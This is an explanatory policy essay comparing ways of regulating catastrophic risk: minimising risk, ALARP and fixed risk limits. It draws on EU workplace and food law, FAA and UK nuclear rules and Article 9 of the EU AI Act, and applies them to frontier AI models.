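The European Commission challenged the British approach in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), case C-127/05. The EU's 1989 framework directive on workplace safety obliges employers to protect their workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work. The British Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 limits that duty with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Commission argued that this let employers escape responsibility because of cost, although the directive's preamble says that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations.

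The United Kingdom replied that an employer could escape criminal liability only by proving gross disproportion, and that its courts disregarded the employer's financial position, so lack of money was no defence. The government also pointed to the country's accident rate, one of the lowest in the EU. ETUI-REHS objected that those figures covered only a tiny part of the deaths and illnesses that work causes.

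On 14 June 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held first that the directive does not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. It then considered how far the duty to ensure safety extends. The Commission had conceded that employers do not have to eliminate all risk, and that some risks are too small to require preventive measures. But the Commission had not explained clearly what the duty did require, so it could not show that the British clause did not meet it.

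The European Court of Justice found that the Commission had not proved its case, but it did not hold that a cost test satisfies EU safety law. A report by ETUI-REHS, issued on the day of the ruling, overstated the Court's reasoning when it described the judgment as accepting that financial considerations can limit an employer's duty. That was still the practical result, because Britain kept its clause.

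In a non-binding opinion, Advocate General Mengozzi also recommended that the Court dismiss the case, but he rejected the cost test. *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) reports that he thought employers should have to do whatever is technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk. He considered cost-benefit analysis impermissible even if it rarely favoured the employer. The Court did not adopt this part of his opinion, but McDonald, a barrister, called the opinion "highly persuasive" and expected claimants to rely on it in British courts.

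In *The Oracle has spoken*, another lawyer's commentary, Stewart (2007) reads the judgment as imposing a duty to take particular preventive measures, but not to guarantee a safe result. He also describes how Ireland avoided the dispute by keeping the phrase "reasonably practicable" but redefining it to match the directive's narrow exception for unforeseeable and exceptional events.

Neither an AI developer nor a campaigner could use C-127/05 to show whether EU law generally accepts ALARP. Whether cost counts depends on the particular law. The EU legislature can exclude cost, at least on paper, as it did in the carcinogens directive and the medical device regulation.

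### Food with and without a safe dose

Food law keeps some risks below a limit and reduces others as far as possible, depending on how the substance causes harm. The European Commission's Communication of 2000 lists ALARA (as low as reasonably achievable) for certain toxic contaminants. It also lists the acceptable daily intake, which risk assessors set using a safety factor that depends on how uncertain the data are. They do not set an acceptable daily intake for substances known to damage genes or cause cancer.

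Many substances are harmless in small amounts because the body breaks them down or repairs the damage. Toxicologists look for the highest dose that does not harm animals and divide it by a safety factor, often 100. Reducing intake below the resulting level would bring little or no benefit, so a limit is enough. A substance that damages DNA is different, because a single altered cell might grow into a tumour. Toxicologists usually assume that the risk falls with the dose but reaches zero only when the dose does. On that assumption, any daily intake above zero would lead to some cancers.

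ALARA suits contaminants such as aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on nuts and grain, because they have no known safe dose and nobody can keep them out of food entirely. The first reason alone would not be enough, because regulators could instead demand a dose of zero, as they can for an additive that manufacturers put in deliberately. To demand zero aflatoxins, they would have to ban nuts and grain.

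For AI, the nearest equivalent of a dose is a model's level of ability, together with the number of people who can use it. Models below some level of ability are probably safe. A model that provides less information about pathogens than a library book gives an attacker no useful help. But nobody has shown where that level lies for frontier models, or whether current models are already above it.

The carcinogens directive has a category that fits this situation better than aflatoxin does. For some substances that harm reproduction, scientists have established a safe level of exposure, and for others they have established that none exists. For the remaining substances, they have established neither. An employer who cannot use one of these in a closed system must reduce the risk "to a minimum" and take into account that there might be no safe level. A similar rule for frontier AI would require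 developers to minimise risk for as long as the safe level is unknown, without assuming that every model is dangerous.

Companies build frontier AI deliberately, so in that respect it resembles a food additive more than a contaminant, and a regulator can refuse a new model. If AI regulation followed food law completely, the lack of a known safe level could justify refusing a model more easily than it could justify keeping the risk as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Developers could reply that the danger is inseparable from something useful, as with mould on grain, because the knowledge of viruses that helps a vaccine researcher may also help an attacker. That is often true, but the case for ALARA then depends on the model's value, which someone has to weigh against the risk.

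### An ALARP calculation

ALARP can give a definite answer if someone supplies the numbers. Suppose a frontier model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, which is an expected 1,000 deaths a year. A new safeguard that halves the chance would prevent an expected 500 deaths a year.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, an estimated £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers costs such as lost production. The safeguard is therefore worth 500 × £2,264,000, or about £1.13 billion a year.

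An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard if it cost more than that. ALARP multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a measure is not worth doing if its costs divided by its benefits exceed this factor. HSE has no fixed method for choosing the factor, but its guidance reports rules of thumb from the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt the safeguard unless it cost more than £11.3 billion a year.

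Further safeguards might halve the risk again, but each halving saves half as many lives as the one before.

| Halving | Yearly chance afterwards | Expected lives saved per year | Value | Highest cost required at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 2,000 | 500 | £1.13 billion | £11.3 billion |
| Second | 1 in 4,000 | 250 | £0.57 billion | £5.7 billion |
| Third | 1 in 8,000 | 125 | £0.28 billion | £2.8 billion |

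If each halving of the risk costs £5 billion a year, ALARP requires two halvings but not a third, which leaves a 1-in-4,000 chance each year of a million deaths, or 250 expected deaths a year. With a disproportion factor of 2, the developer would not have to make even the first halving, because the most it would have to spend on it is about £2.3 billion a year.

The same calculation can include the option of not releasing the model. That would save all 1,000 expected lives, worth £2.26 billion, so at a factor of 10 the developer would have to withhold the model unless doing so cost more than £22.6 billion a year. Strict minimising requires someone to decide in advance whether withholding the model counts as an option, while ALARP can treat it as one more measure with a cost. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* counts savings to the company against that cost, so a developer would have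 to subtract whatever it saved by not running the model.

The result depends far more on the probability of an attack than on the value of a life. The developer must spend up to £113 million on the first halving if the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, and up to £1.13 trillion if it is 1 in 10. HSE recommends testing how far the outcome changes when the values change, but here the test would only show that almost any cost could be justified or unjustified, depending on the probability assumed. ALARP therefore depends on an estimate of risk almost as much as bounding does.

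The calculation also counts a million deaths in one attack the same as a million deaths in separate accidents at work, and leaves out the wider damage to society. HSE's guidance requires companies to consider the extent and severity of major accidents, which would favour a high factor. In its 2004 principles, HSE also rules out any activity whose risk is unacceptable until somebody makes it safer, however much that would cost.

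Any decision to stop reducing risk implies a price on life. A developer that refuses the third halving of risk at £5 billion a year has declined to pay £40 million for each expected life saved. ETUI-REHS objected to the British cost test because workers had long fought to stop employers from putting a price on their lives and health. Strict minimising avoids such a price only if nobody ever stops while a further measure is available.

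### The case for minimising

The usual argument for minimising risk is that no safe level is known. If every release of a frontier model might contribute to a catastrophe, a limit officially permits some of that risk, including risk that the developer could have removed cheaply. This is a good reason to require cheap safeguards even from a developer that meets a limit, but not a good reason to do without a limit. The EU sets limit values for carcinogens with no known safe level, because a limit can mark the most exposure society will tolerate without implying that lower exposure is harmless.

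A second argument for minimising risk is that it requires companies to keep improving safety. Once a company meets a limit, the limit gives it no reason to do better, even if a new safeguard costs almost nothing. The 1989 framework directive, by contrast, requires employers to adapt to technical progress and to aim to improve existing conditions. This matters more for AI than for most products, because both models and safeguards change quickly. A duty to minimise also gives some protection against error, since a developer that wrongly believes its model is below the limit may otherwise stop work on safety.

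The strength of that pressure depends on who decides what is possible. If the test is what other companies do, a developer only has to match its competitors, and they can all lower their standards together. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that in January 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to compete with OpenAI. ETUI-REHS quotes the legal scholar Diana Kloss, who wrote that the British standard of reasonable practicability "is only that of average, not of pioneer". Requiring companies to minimise risk can even discourage research on safeguards, because a company that invents an expensive one may then have to use it.

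Regulators can answer part of this objection by judging for themselves what is possible instead of relying on industry practice. But they can also keep pushing companies to reduce risk under bounding if they tighten limits as technology improves. The EU has amended the carcinogens directive repeatedly since 2017, and several of the amendments added limit values or tightened existing ones. Such legislation is slow, however, and a new generation of AI models can appear within months. Minimising therefore has an advantage here, provided that someone outside the industry checks what developers could have done.

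The third argument is that minimising needs no agreed number. People disagree deeply about what chance of a catastrophe would be acceptable, and few politicians want to name one. Strict minimising requires only comparisons, and a developer can often tell that a model is safer with a filter than without it, even if nobody can estimate either risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that "as far as possible" has symbolic force, because it signals that the regulator will not tolerate recklessness. That may discourage companies from resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs.

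The comparison fails when a measure reduces one risk and increases another. For example, a model that refuses to discuss software vulnerabilities gives less help to criminals planning attacks, but also to the people who repair the software. To choose between refusing and answering, the developer has to estimate the size of both effects. Developers also need an estimate if they are allowed to reject a measure because of its cost, since nobody can call a cost grossly disproportionate without some idea of how much risk the measure removes.

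The disagreement about acceptable risk also remains, because someone must still decide which options count and when the developer may stop reducing risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino warn that under "as far as possible" these decisions pass to technical standards bodies, whose members come mostly from the industry and have little experience of weighing public interests. A government that avoids naming an acceptable risk may therefore leave that decision to the companies that create the risk.

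## Keeping risk below an accepted limit

A bounding rule lets an activity go ahead only if its risk is at or below a stated limit. The rule does not prescribe safeguards, so the developer of a frontier model may choose its own as long as the residual risk does not exceed the limit.

Keeping risk below an accepted limit is close to ordinary risk management, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as eliminating a risk or reducing it to an acceptable level. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung call these limits "risk thresholds" in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In the simplest version, a company whose risk estimate is above the threshold adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.

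### Best guesses and upper estimates

Nobody can measure the risk of a rare catastrophe directly, so a bounding rule has to specify which estimate of the risk must meet the limit. The ordinary form of the rule uses the best guess, while the precautionary form uses an upper estimate that the true risk is unlikely to exceed.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and assessors give two systems the same best guess, 1 in 50,000. They have studied one system for years and are 95% confident that its risk is no higher than 1 in 25,000. The other is new, and they are 95% confident only that its risk is no higher than 1 in 2,000. Both systems pass on the best guess, but the new one fails on the upper estimate. Its developer can respond by making it safer or by learning more about it, since better evidence may lower the upper estimate even if the best guess stays the same.

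Regulators can also allow for error by keeping their best estimate of the risk and lowering the limit. Koessler and colleagues favour this margin of safety, and think it should be larger for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. A fixed margin is simpler, but it treats the familiar system and the new one alike. Both pass if the regulator divides the limit by five, and both fail if it divides the limit by ten.

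The precautionary form requires a second decision about how confident the assessors must be that the risk is below the limit. At 95% confidence, they accept a 1-in-20 chance that the true risk is above their upper estimate. If they had to be certain, they would have to stop almost every new technology, as under the maximal reading of the precautionary principle. Politicians who set a limit but no confidence level therefore leave part of the decision to the assessors.

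### What a limit has to specify

A limit of 1 in 10,000 means little until someone specifies which harms it covers, over what period and to whom. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the new one allowed only slightly more total risk, even though it was more than three times as high as each old limit.

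The period over which risk is measured also matters. Aviation regulators count risk per flight hour and nuclear regulators per year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches their business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. An attack that began with a model's advice could then fall outside the 12 months.

Many regulators set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for the risk that a single event kills many people. A common individual limit is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. An activity that exposed each of 60 million people to that chance would meet the limit but cause an average of 60 deaths a year. If those people could only die all at once, the same individual risk would mean a one-in-a-million chance each year that all 60 million would die. A limit on individual risk alone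 would therefore protect poorly against an engineered pandemic.

Limits for large accidents vary widely. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels.

Some regulators also tighten the limit faster than the number of deaths grows. The Dutch nuclear limit is inversely proportional to the square of the number of deaths. It allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for a hundred and 1 in a billion for a thousand. An accident with a thousand deaths must therefore be ten thousand times rarer than one with ten, rather than the hundred times rarer that a limit on probability multiplied by severity would require.

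### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known industrial risk limit comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the average probability of a catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. This limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, so an aircraft with 100 possible failures of this kind could have a combined risk of one in 10 million per flight hour.

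The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of such accidents. This gave them a limit of one in 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. Adding up the chances of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them.

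The limit is therefore based on a rough estimate of causes and an assumed number of failures. The FAA keeps it because aircraft certified in this way have been acceptably safe in service. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so a regulator who adopted the same number would lack the evidence that supports it in aviation.

The FAA does not rely only on the limit of one in a billion for catastrophic failures. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a favourable calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A calculated probability up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. Limits are looser for less severe failures, at about one in 10 million per flight hour for those that could seriously injure or kill a small number of passengers.

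For escape equipment and emergency lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of using a probability, because evacuations differ so much that nobody can calculate how likely a failure is to cause deaths. An AI regulator could do the same for risks that nobody can estimate. But this is easier to accept for escape equipment, which matters only after something else has gone wrong, than for the main source of danger.

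### Limits for British nuclear sites

Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation judge nuclear sites with the help of its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). The principles set two thresholds for each kind of risk, an upper one called the "basic safety level" and a lower one called the "basic safety objective".

| Yearly risk from radiation accidents at a site | Upper line | Lower line |
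|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| An accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Koessler and colleagues quote the figures for individual members of the public as risks per plant, but ONR applies them to the combined risk from every facility on a site, so adding reactors to a site does not raise the limit. The limits for large accidents draw on a 1990 report about a proposed power station at Hinkley Point. They cover deaths over 100 years, but only in the United Kingdom, which would make little sense for a model with users all over the world.

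Inspectors compare ONR's limits with a best estimate of the risk rather than an upper estimate, so the limits are not precautionary in that respect. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft of the next edition, explains that the underlying scheme is based on actual industrial data, so a fair comparison needs a realistic figure. An AI regulator that applied the limit of 1 in 10,000 to an upper estimate would be stricter than ONR. That may well be justified for a technology with so little accident data, but the regulator could not defend it as the nuclear standard.

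ONR allows for uncertainty in other ways. Under the 2014 principles, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the risk when an operator only just meets a target. For certain faults, analysts must assume that a person outside the site stays at the point of greatest radiation for as long as possible. Where the hazard is great or the risk is very uncertain, inspectors may concentrate on the hazard instead of its estimated probability.

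### Why neither rule is always the stricter

In a hypothetical example with two systems, the accepted limit is a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per year. System A's yearly risk is 1 in 20,000, and a cheap measure would cut it to 1 in 100,000. System B's yearly risk is still 1 in 1,000 after its operator has taken every feasible measure.

| System | Current risk | Further measures | Bounding | Minimising |
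|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 20,000 | A cheap one would give 1 in 100,000 | May proceed as it is | Must take the measure |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | None | Must stop | May proceed |

Minimising risk is the stricter requirement for system A, while keeping risk below an accepted limit is stricter for system B. The result for B assumes that shutting a system down does not count as a feasible way to reduce risk. If it did, minimising risk would ban both systems.

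The two rules can also fail by very different amounts. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 1,000 people. Bounding allows the operator of A to skip the cheap measure, which would prevent 0.04 expected deaths a year. Minimising allows system B to run, and B causes one expected death a year, 25 times as many. Minimising on its own sets no upper limit on expected deaths. If estimates are accurate, a system that meets bounding's limit causes at most 0.1 expected deaths a year, so ignoring cheap measures can't add more than that.

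Stopping system B also means losing any good it does. If it saved 50 lives a year, shutting it down would do more harm than its accidents. Bounding doesn't allow that argument once a limit is in force. Koessler and colleagues think benefits should be considered when defining the limit, which can be less strict for more beneficial activities.

When a technology is poorly understood, applying bounding cautiously will often require the same safeguards as minimising risk. Suppose the best guess for system A is still 1 in 20,000, but its upper estimate is 1 in 5,000. Under the precautionary form of bounding, the system can no longer go ahead. If the cheap measure also cuts the upper estimate fivefold, to 1 in 25,000, the operator must adopt it or something equally effective to proceed.

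### The three British zones

British regulators combine the two rules in a scheme that the Health and Safety Executive developed for nuclear power stations and later extended to workplace risks generally. The scheme sets an upper and a lower line. Risks above the upper line are unacceptable, and the regulator rules out the activity unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. Risks between the lines are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Risks below the lower line are broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not press for further reductions.

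The upper line is a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. The lower line is 1 in a million for both.

If the regulator also used 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as the limits for catastrophic risk, system A would fall in the middle zone and its operator would have to take the cheap measure. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, system A would still be in that zone, so the operator would have to keep looking for reasonable improvements. System B would be in the unacceptable zone and would have to stop. In both cases, the scheme gives the stricter of the two answers.

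In practice, facilities can sometimes operate above the upper line. ONR's predecessor renamed it from "basic safety limit" to "basic safety level", and Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* explains that operators could then exceed it if they had an extremely robust ALARP case. ONR expects new facilities to meet the line. An older one may keep running above it only if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting it down. If the line is also a legal limit, such as the yearly dose of 20 millisieverts for people who work with radiation, an operator who exceeds it must restore compliance.

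A British regulator might therefore tolerate an old system B for a while but should not approve a new one. A new frontier model is more like a new plant than an old one, so its developer would have little claim to the same tolerance.

The 2026 draft also changes the lower line. Under the 2014 principles, inspectors may stop asking for improvements once risk is below this line, but the operator "is not given the option of stopping at this level". The operator's legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures continues however small the risk is. In the draft, ONR renames the line the "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to treat it as a target. ONR (2026) explains in its consultation document that the line marks where its own attention should end, even if further reductions are technically possible. The lower line for the dose that people outside a site receive in normal operation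 rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, while the lines for deaths from accidents stay the same. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expected the final version in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

### What remains in dispute

A regulator who adopts both rules must still decide where to draw the two lines. If they coincide, the middle zone disappears and only bounding is left. If no risk exceeds the upper line and the lower line is at zero, the middle zone covers the whole scale and only ALARP is left. People who prefer bounding and people who prefer minimising can therefore both accept the scheme, with the first group arguing for a narrow middle zone and the second for a wide one.

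The British nuclear industry is now debating this question. In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) found that many stakeholders wanted a fresh look at how regulators and companies apply ALARP. According to a British report quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, ALARP sometimes works as "a ratchet that demands ever-lower risk levels", even when the benefits are negligible. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommends that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable.

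The UK government responded that it would keep safety standards in line with international norms but apply them proportionately, "including in relation to cost". According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and an expert panel was due to report by June 2026 on how the industry applies the three zones. In late July ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings and intended to revise its framework after receiving them.

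Whether an operator should be free to stop at the lower line depends on how many people are at risk. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying from an accident there. A measure that removed the risk entirely would save 0.001 expected lives a year, so little would be lost if the operator did nothing. At the British value of £2.26 million per life and a disproportion factor of 10, ALARP would require the operator to spend at most about £23,000 a year on the measure.

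If the same individual risk applied to 60 million people, the measure would save an expected 60 lives a year, and ALARP could require spending up to £1.36 billion on it. The complaint about a ratchet is therefore much stronger for a local hazard than for a model that might contribute to a pandemic. For such a model, a lower line at which the developer may stop reducing risk would have to limit total expected deaths or the probability of the catastrophe.

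### Arguments for limits

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds help companies allocate safety work consistently. Without them, a company might set the levels of biology and hacking ability at which a model needs safeguards, and unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. If it measures both dangers in expected deaths, it can apply the same limit to each. Koessler and colleagues concede that the company could get this benefit from risk estimates without setting a limit.

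Setting the same limit for every danger also does not guarantee that money goes where it saves the most lives. Suppose a company may cause at most one expected death a year through each danger. Its biological risk is two expected deaths a year, and reducing that to one would cost £200 million a year. Its cyber risk is 0.9 expected deaths a year, and £5 million a year would prevent 0.5 of them. The limit requires the company to spend the £200 million but not the £5 million. ALARP would require the £5 million but not the £200 million, because at a factor of 10 it requires spending of up to £22.6 million per expected life saved, whatever the danger.

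The argument about motivated reasoning is stronger. A company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to decide afterwards that the model's risk is acceptable, whatever the estimate. A limit fixed beforehand prevents the company from adjusting its standard to the result, unless the company set the limit itself and can change it. Even then, the company can adjust the estimate. The argument is therefore strongest when a regulator sets the limit, which Koessler and colleagues also prefer because the public bears much of the harm.

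A limit also ties a risk estimate to a decision. Companies can commission risk assessments and then ignore them, but when a limit applies, an estimate above it has a consequence known in advance. If that consequence is only another meeting, the company can ignore the assessment almost as easily as before.

Limits leave companies free to choose their safeguards, and Koessler and colleagues think this avoids locking in measures that may soon be out of date. A regulator who required a particular filter in 2024 might have had to rewrite the rule for later models, while a limit on the chance of a biological attack would still apply. Companies also benefit from finding cheaper safeguards. But the regulator has to check estimates of how many attacks a filter prevents, which is much harder than checking that the filter exists.

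The most basic argument for a limit on risk is that it applies to the harm itself. Rules about computing power or model ability use a substitute for risk, so they can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But a substitute that inspectors can measure may protect people better than a direct limit that they cannot check.

### Arguments against limits

A limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If a model can go on sale at 1 in 11,000 but not at 1 in 9,000, a company can gain a lot from small changes to uncertain assumptions. Because a small revision "does not make an unsafe situation safe", the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) warns its inspectors not to be drawn into arguments about refining a calculation to meet a target.

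Koessler and colleagues recommend that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and give each of them only one step to judge. For a biological attack, separate people could estimate how much a model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the pathogen, and producing, preparing and releasing it. None of them could easily manipulate the overall result. Splitting the work protects less against optimism that all the assessors share. If each of five probabilities is half of what it should be, multiplying them gives a final figure that is 32 times too low.

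ALARP has the same problem, because a company that wants to reject a safeguard as too expensive benefits from a low estimate of the risk. Strictly minimising risk mostly avoids it, since that rarely requires an estimate.

Another objection is that frontier AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with too many consequences for its developer to foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that a limit need not cover all of them. Regulators could restrict it to single events that cause large-scale harm, especially where no other company between the developer and the victim could be held to account. They could also leave out indirect effects such as job losses. This answers the objection better for biological attacks than for loss of control, because regulators cannot easily define the scope of a danger when nobody can list the forms it might take.

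Setting a limit also requires moral judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly each time they release a model.

Limits can also encourage complacency in companies that already meet them. Koessler and colleagues do not list this objection, but they note that ALARP, which the British scheme adds to its limits, may keep companies working to reduce risk. ALARP is a weaker safeguard below the scheme's lower line, where the operator's duty continues but inspectors no longer press for improvements. A company close to its limit also has a commercial reason to reduce risk further, because new evidence could raise its estimated risk above the limit and force it to withdraw its product.

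Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against limits is that AI risk is hard to estimate. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company would use a risk threshold to work out the capability threshold, the level of model ability at which extra safeguards become necessary, and would then rely mainly on tests of ability. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide which general requirements to set for power plants. If a risk estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to inform its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could still leave the capability threshold unchanged if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate or if the ability brought large benefits.

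The proposal by Koessler and colleagues is weaker than bounding, because a model may still go on sale when its estimated risk is above the threshold. They conclude that because risk estimates are unreliable, a limit alone should not decide whether a model is sold. Under precautionary bounding, by contrast, an unreliable estimate raises the upper estimate of risk, and the developer has to keep the model off the market until it has better evidence or a safer model.

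## What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The AI Act defines "high-risk" systems mainly by what people use them for. They include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, systems for policing and migration control, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A frontier model is not itself a high-risk system, and Article 55 sets separate duties for the most capable models. But a company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model has to follow the rules for high-risk systems. A single paragraph of those rules requires the company both to reduce risk as far as possible and to keep it below an accepted limit.

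### A duty to reduce risk and a test of what remains

Article 9 applies to the provider, the Act's term for whoever markets a system under their own name. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them.

Paragraph 5 determines how far those measures must go. The current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, combines a minimising rule with a bounding rule. Under the minimising rule, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design and development. Under the bounding rule, the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the paragraph sets no numerical limit.

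Suppose a company develops software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and decides that the software may give low priority to at most 1 in 1,000 heart attacks. If the software misses 1 in 2,000 and a redesign would halve that, the company meets its own limit but must still carry out the redesign. If it misses 1 in 200 and nobody knows how to improve it, the company has done everything feasible but may not sell it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reached the same conclusion about the drafts of the Act, writing that it is "no good" to reduce risk as far as feasible if the remaining risk is intolerably high compared with the benefits.

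Providers therefore have to satisfy whichever rule is stricter in their case. The British three-zone scheme has a similar effect, but British regulators stop pressing for improvements once a risk is very small, whereas Article 9 sets no such threshold.

The requirement to keep risk acceptable is weaker than it looks, because the provider is the first to judge what is acceptable. The company whose software misses 1 in 200 heart attacks could decide that 1 in 100 is acceptable, perhaps because human operators miss some too. Paragraph 8 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the company must choose a pass mark before it sees the results. But the pass mark only has to suit the system's purpose, and it may measure accuracy rather than harm. Article 9 also leaves open whether providers should judge a risk by their best estimate or by a cautious upper estimate.

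Paragraph 3 creates another difficulty because it limits Article 9 to risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by supplying technical information. Taken literally, this excludes any risk that nobody can reasonably reduce, so the provider never has to judge whether such a risk is acceptable. Bounding would then fail for the risks that most need it. A more sensible reading is that paragraph 3 excludes only dangers outside the provider's influence, such as a shortage of ambulances. Most risks from the software itself can be reduced at least somewhat, so they would remain covered.

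### How the wording changed

In its April 2021 proposal, the European Commission took the phrase "as far as possible" from medical device law but left out that law's definition of the phrase, which protects a device's balance of benefit and risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found no explanation for the omission and inferred that the Commission wanted a narrow reading, with no allowance for the benefits society loses because of safeguards.

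The Council, which represents the member states, proposed limiting the article to the risks "most likely to occur". This would have excluded rare disasters, for which precaution matters most. The final text instead covers all known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The Council also wrote what became paragraph 3, which restricts the article to risks that a provider may reasonably mitigate.

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed further changes, only some of which became law.

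| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
| Experts and outside stakeholders | Not mentioned | Take part when relevant | Not mentioned |
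| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

Some legal scholars think that changing "possible" to "technically feasible" relaxed the requirement, because providers no longer have to minimise risk by any means necessary. In ordinary English the difference is slight, since anything an engineer can do is technically feasible. Similar wording elsewhere in EU law is strict. For example, "technically possible" in the carcinogens directive makes no exception for cost.

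### The argument for reasonableness

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote while the three institutions were preparing to negotiate. They expected "as far as possible" to prove as unworkable for AI as it had for medical devices, because companies would again not know when to stop reducing risk. They thought the "state of the art" would not help much, since the Commission's definition leaves unclear whether technical standards follow it or determine it. They also thought companies would undermine public trust if they concealed their cost calculations.

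They would let providers weigh the same four things that courts consider in negligence cases: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions and how much those precautions reduce the system's usefulness. The maker of the emergency software could then refuse a €50 million redesign expected to prevent one death a century, as long as it explained why. Cost also matters to the public, because an expensive safeguard can put a useful system out of reach. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the systems with the greatest social value, such as those for medical triage, may also pose the highest risks, because they are used where the stakes are high.

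Because companies have an interest in finding safeguards unreasonable, Fraser and Bello y Villarino want doubts resolved in favour of precaution. They suggest ALARP as a "third way" between the Commission's wording and Parliament's. They think it suits AI because it requires more of companies as the risk grows, and because much of the danger from AI lies in unlikely but very grave harms. They also want regulators and affected groups to help decide which risks are acceptable.

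The final text meets these demands only in part. It drops the phrase they attacked, and paragraph 4 refers to "minimising risks more effectively while achieving an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. A provider could use that language to resist a redesign that was absurdly expensive or made the software useless. But the duty to reduce risk has no exception for cost, and Article 9 gives outsiders no role in judging what is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered "technically feasible" workable only if other references to reasonableness softened it, and the negotiators removed several of those references.

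Their argument is convincing against a rule that requires minimising risk with no stopping point. It is less convincing as a case for replacing an acceptable limit with reasonableness, because when the risk is poorly estimated, weighing what is reasonable can be as arbitrary as relying on the "state of the art".

### Is the Act an ALARP scheme?

Teichmann argues in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act already follows ALARP. On this reading, prohibited uses correspond to the unacceptable zone of the British scheme, high-risk systems to the middle zone, where ALARP applies, and minimal-risk systems to the broadly acceptable zone.

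The wording of Article 9 does not support this well, since it contains neither "reasonably practicable" nor "grossly disproportionate". The Commission had also rejected ALARP for medical devices in 2010. The comparison of zones is loose too. British regulators assign an activity to a zone by estimating the yearly chance of death, while the Act classifies a system mostly by its use. A recruitment tool, for example, is high-risk even though it poses no risk of death, and it stays in that category however well it works.

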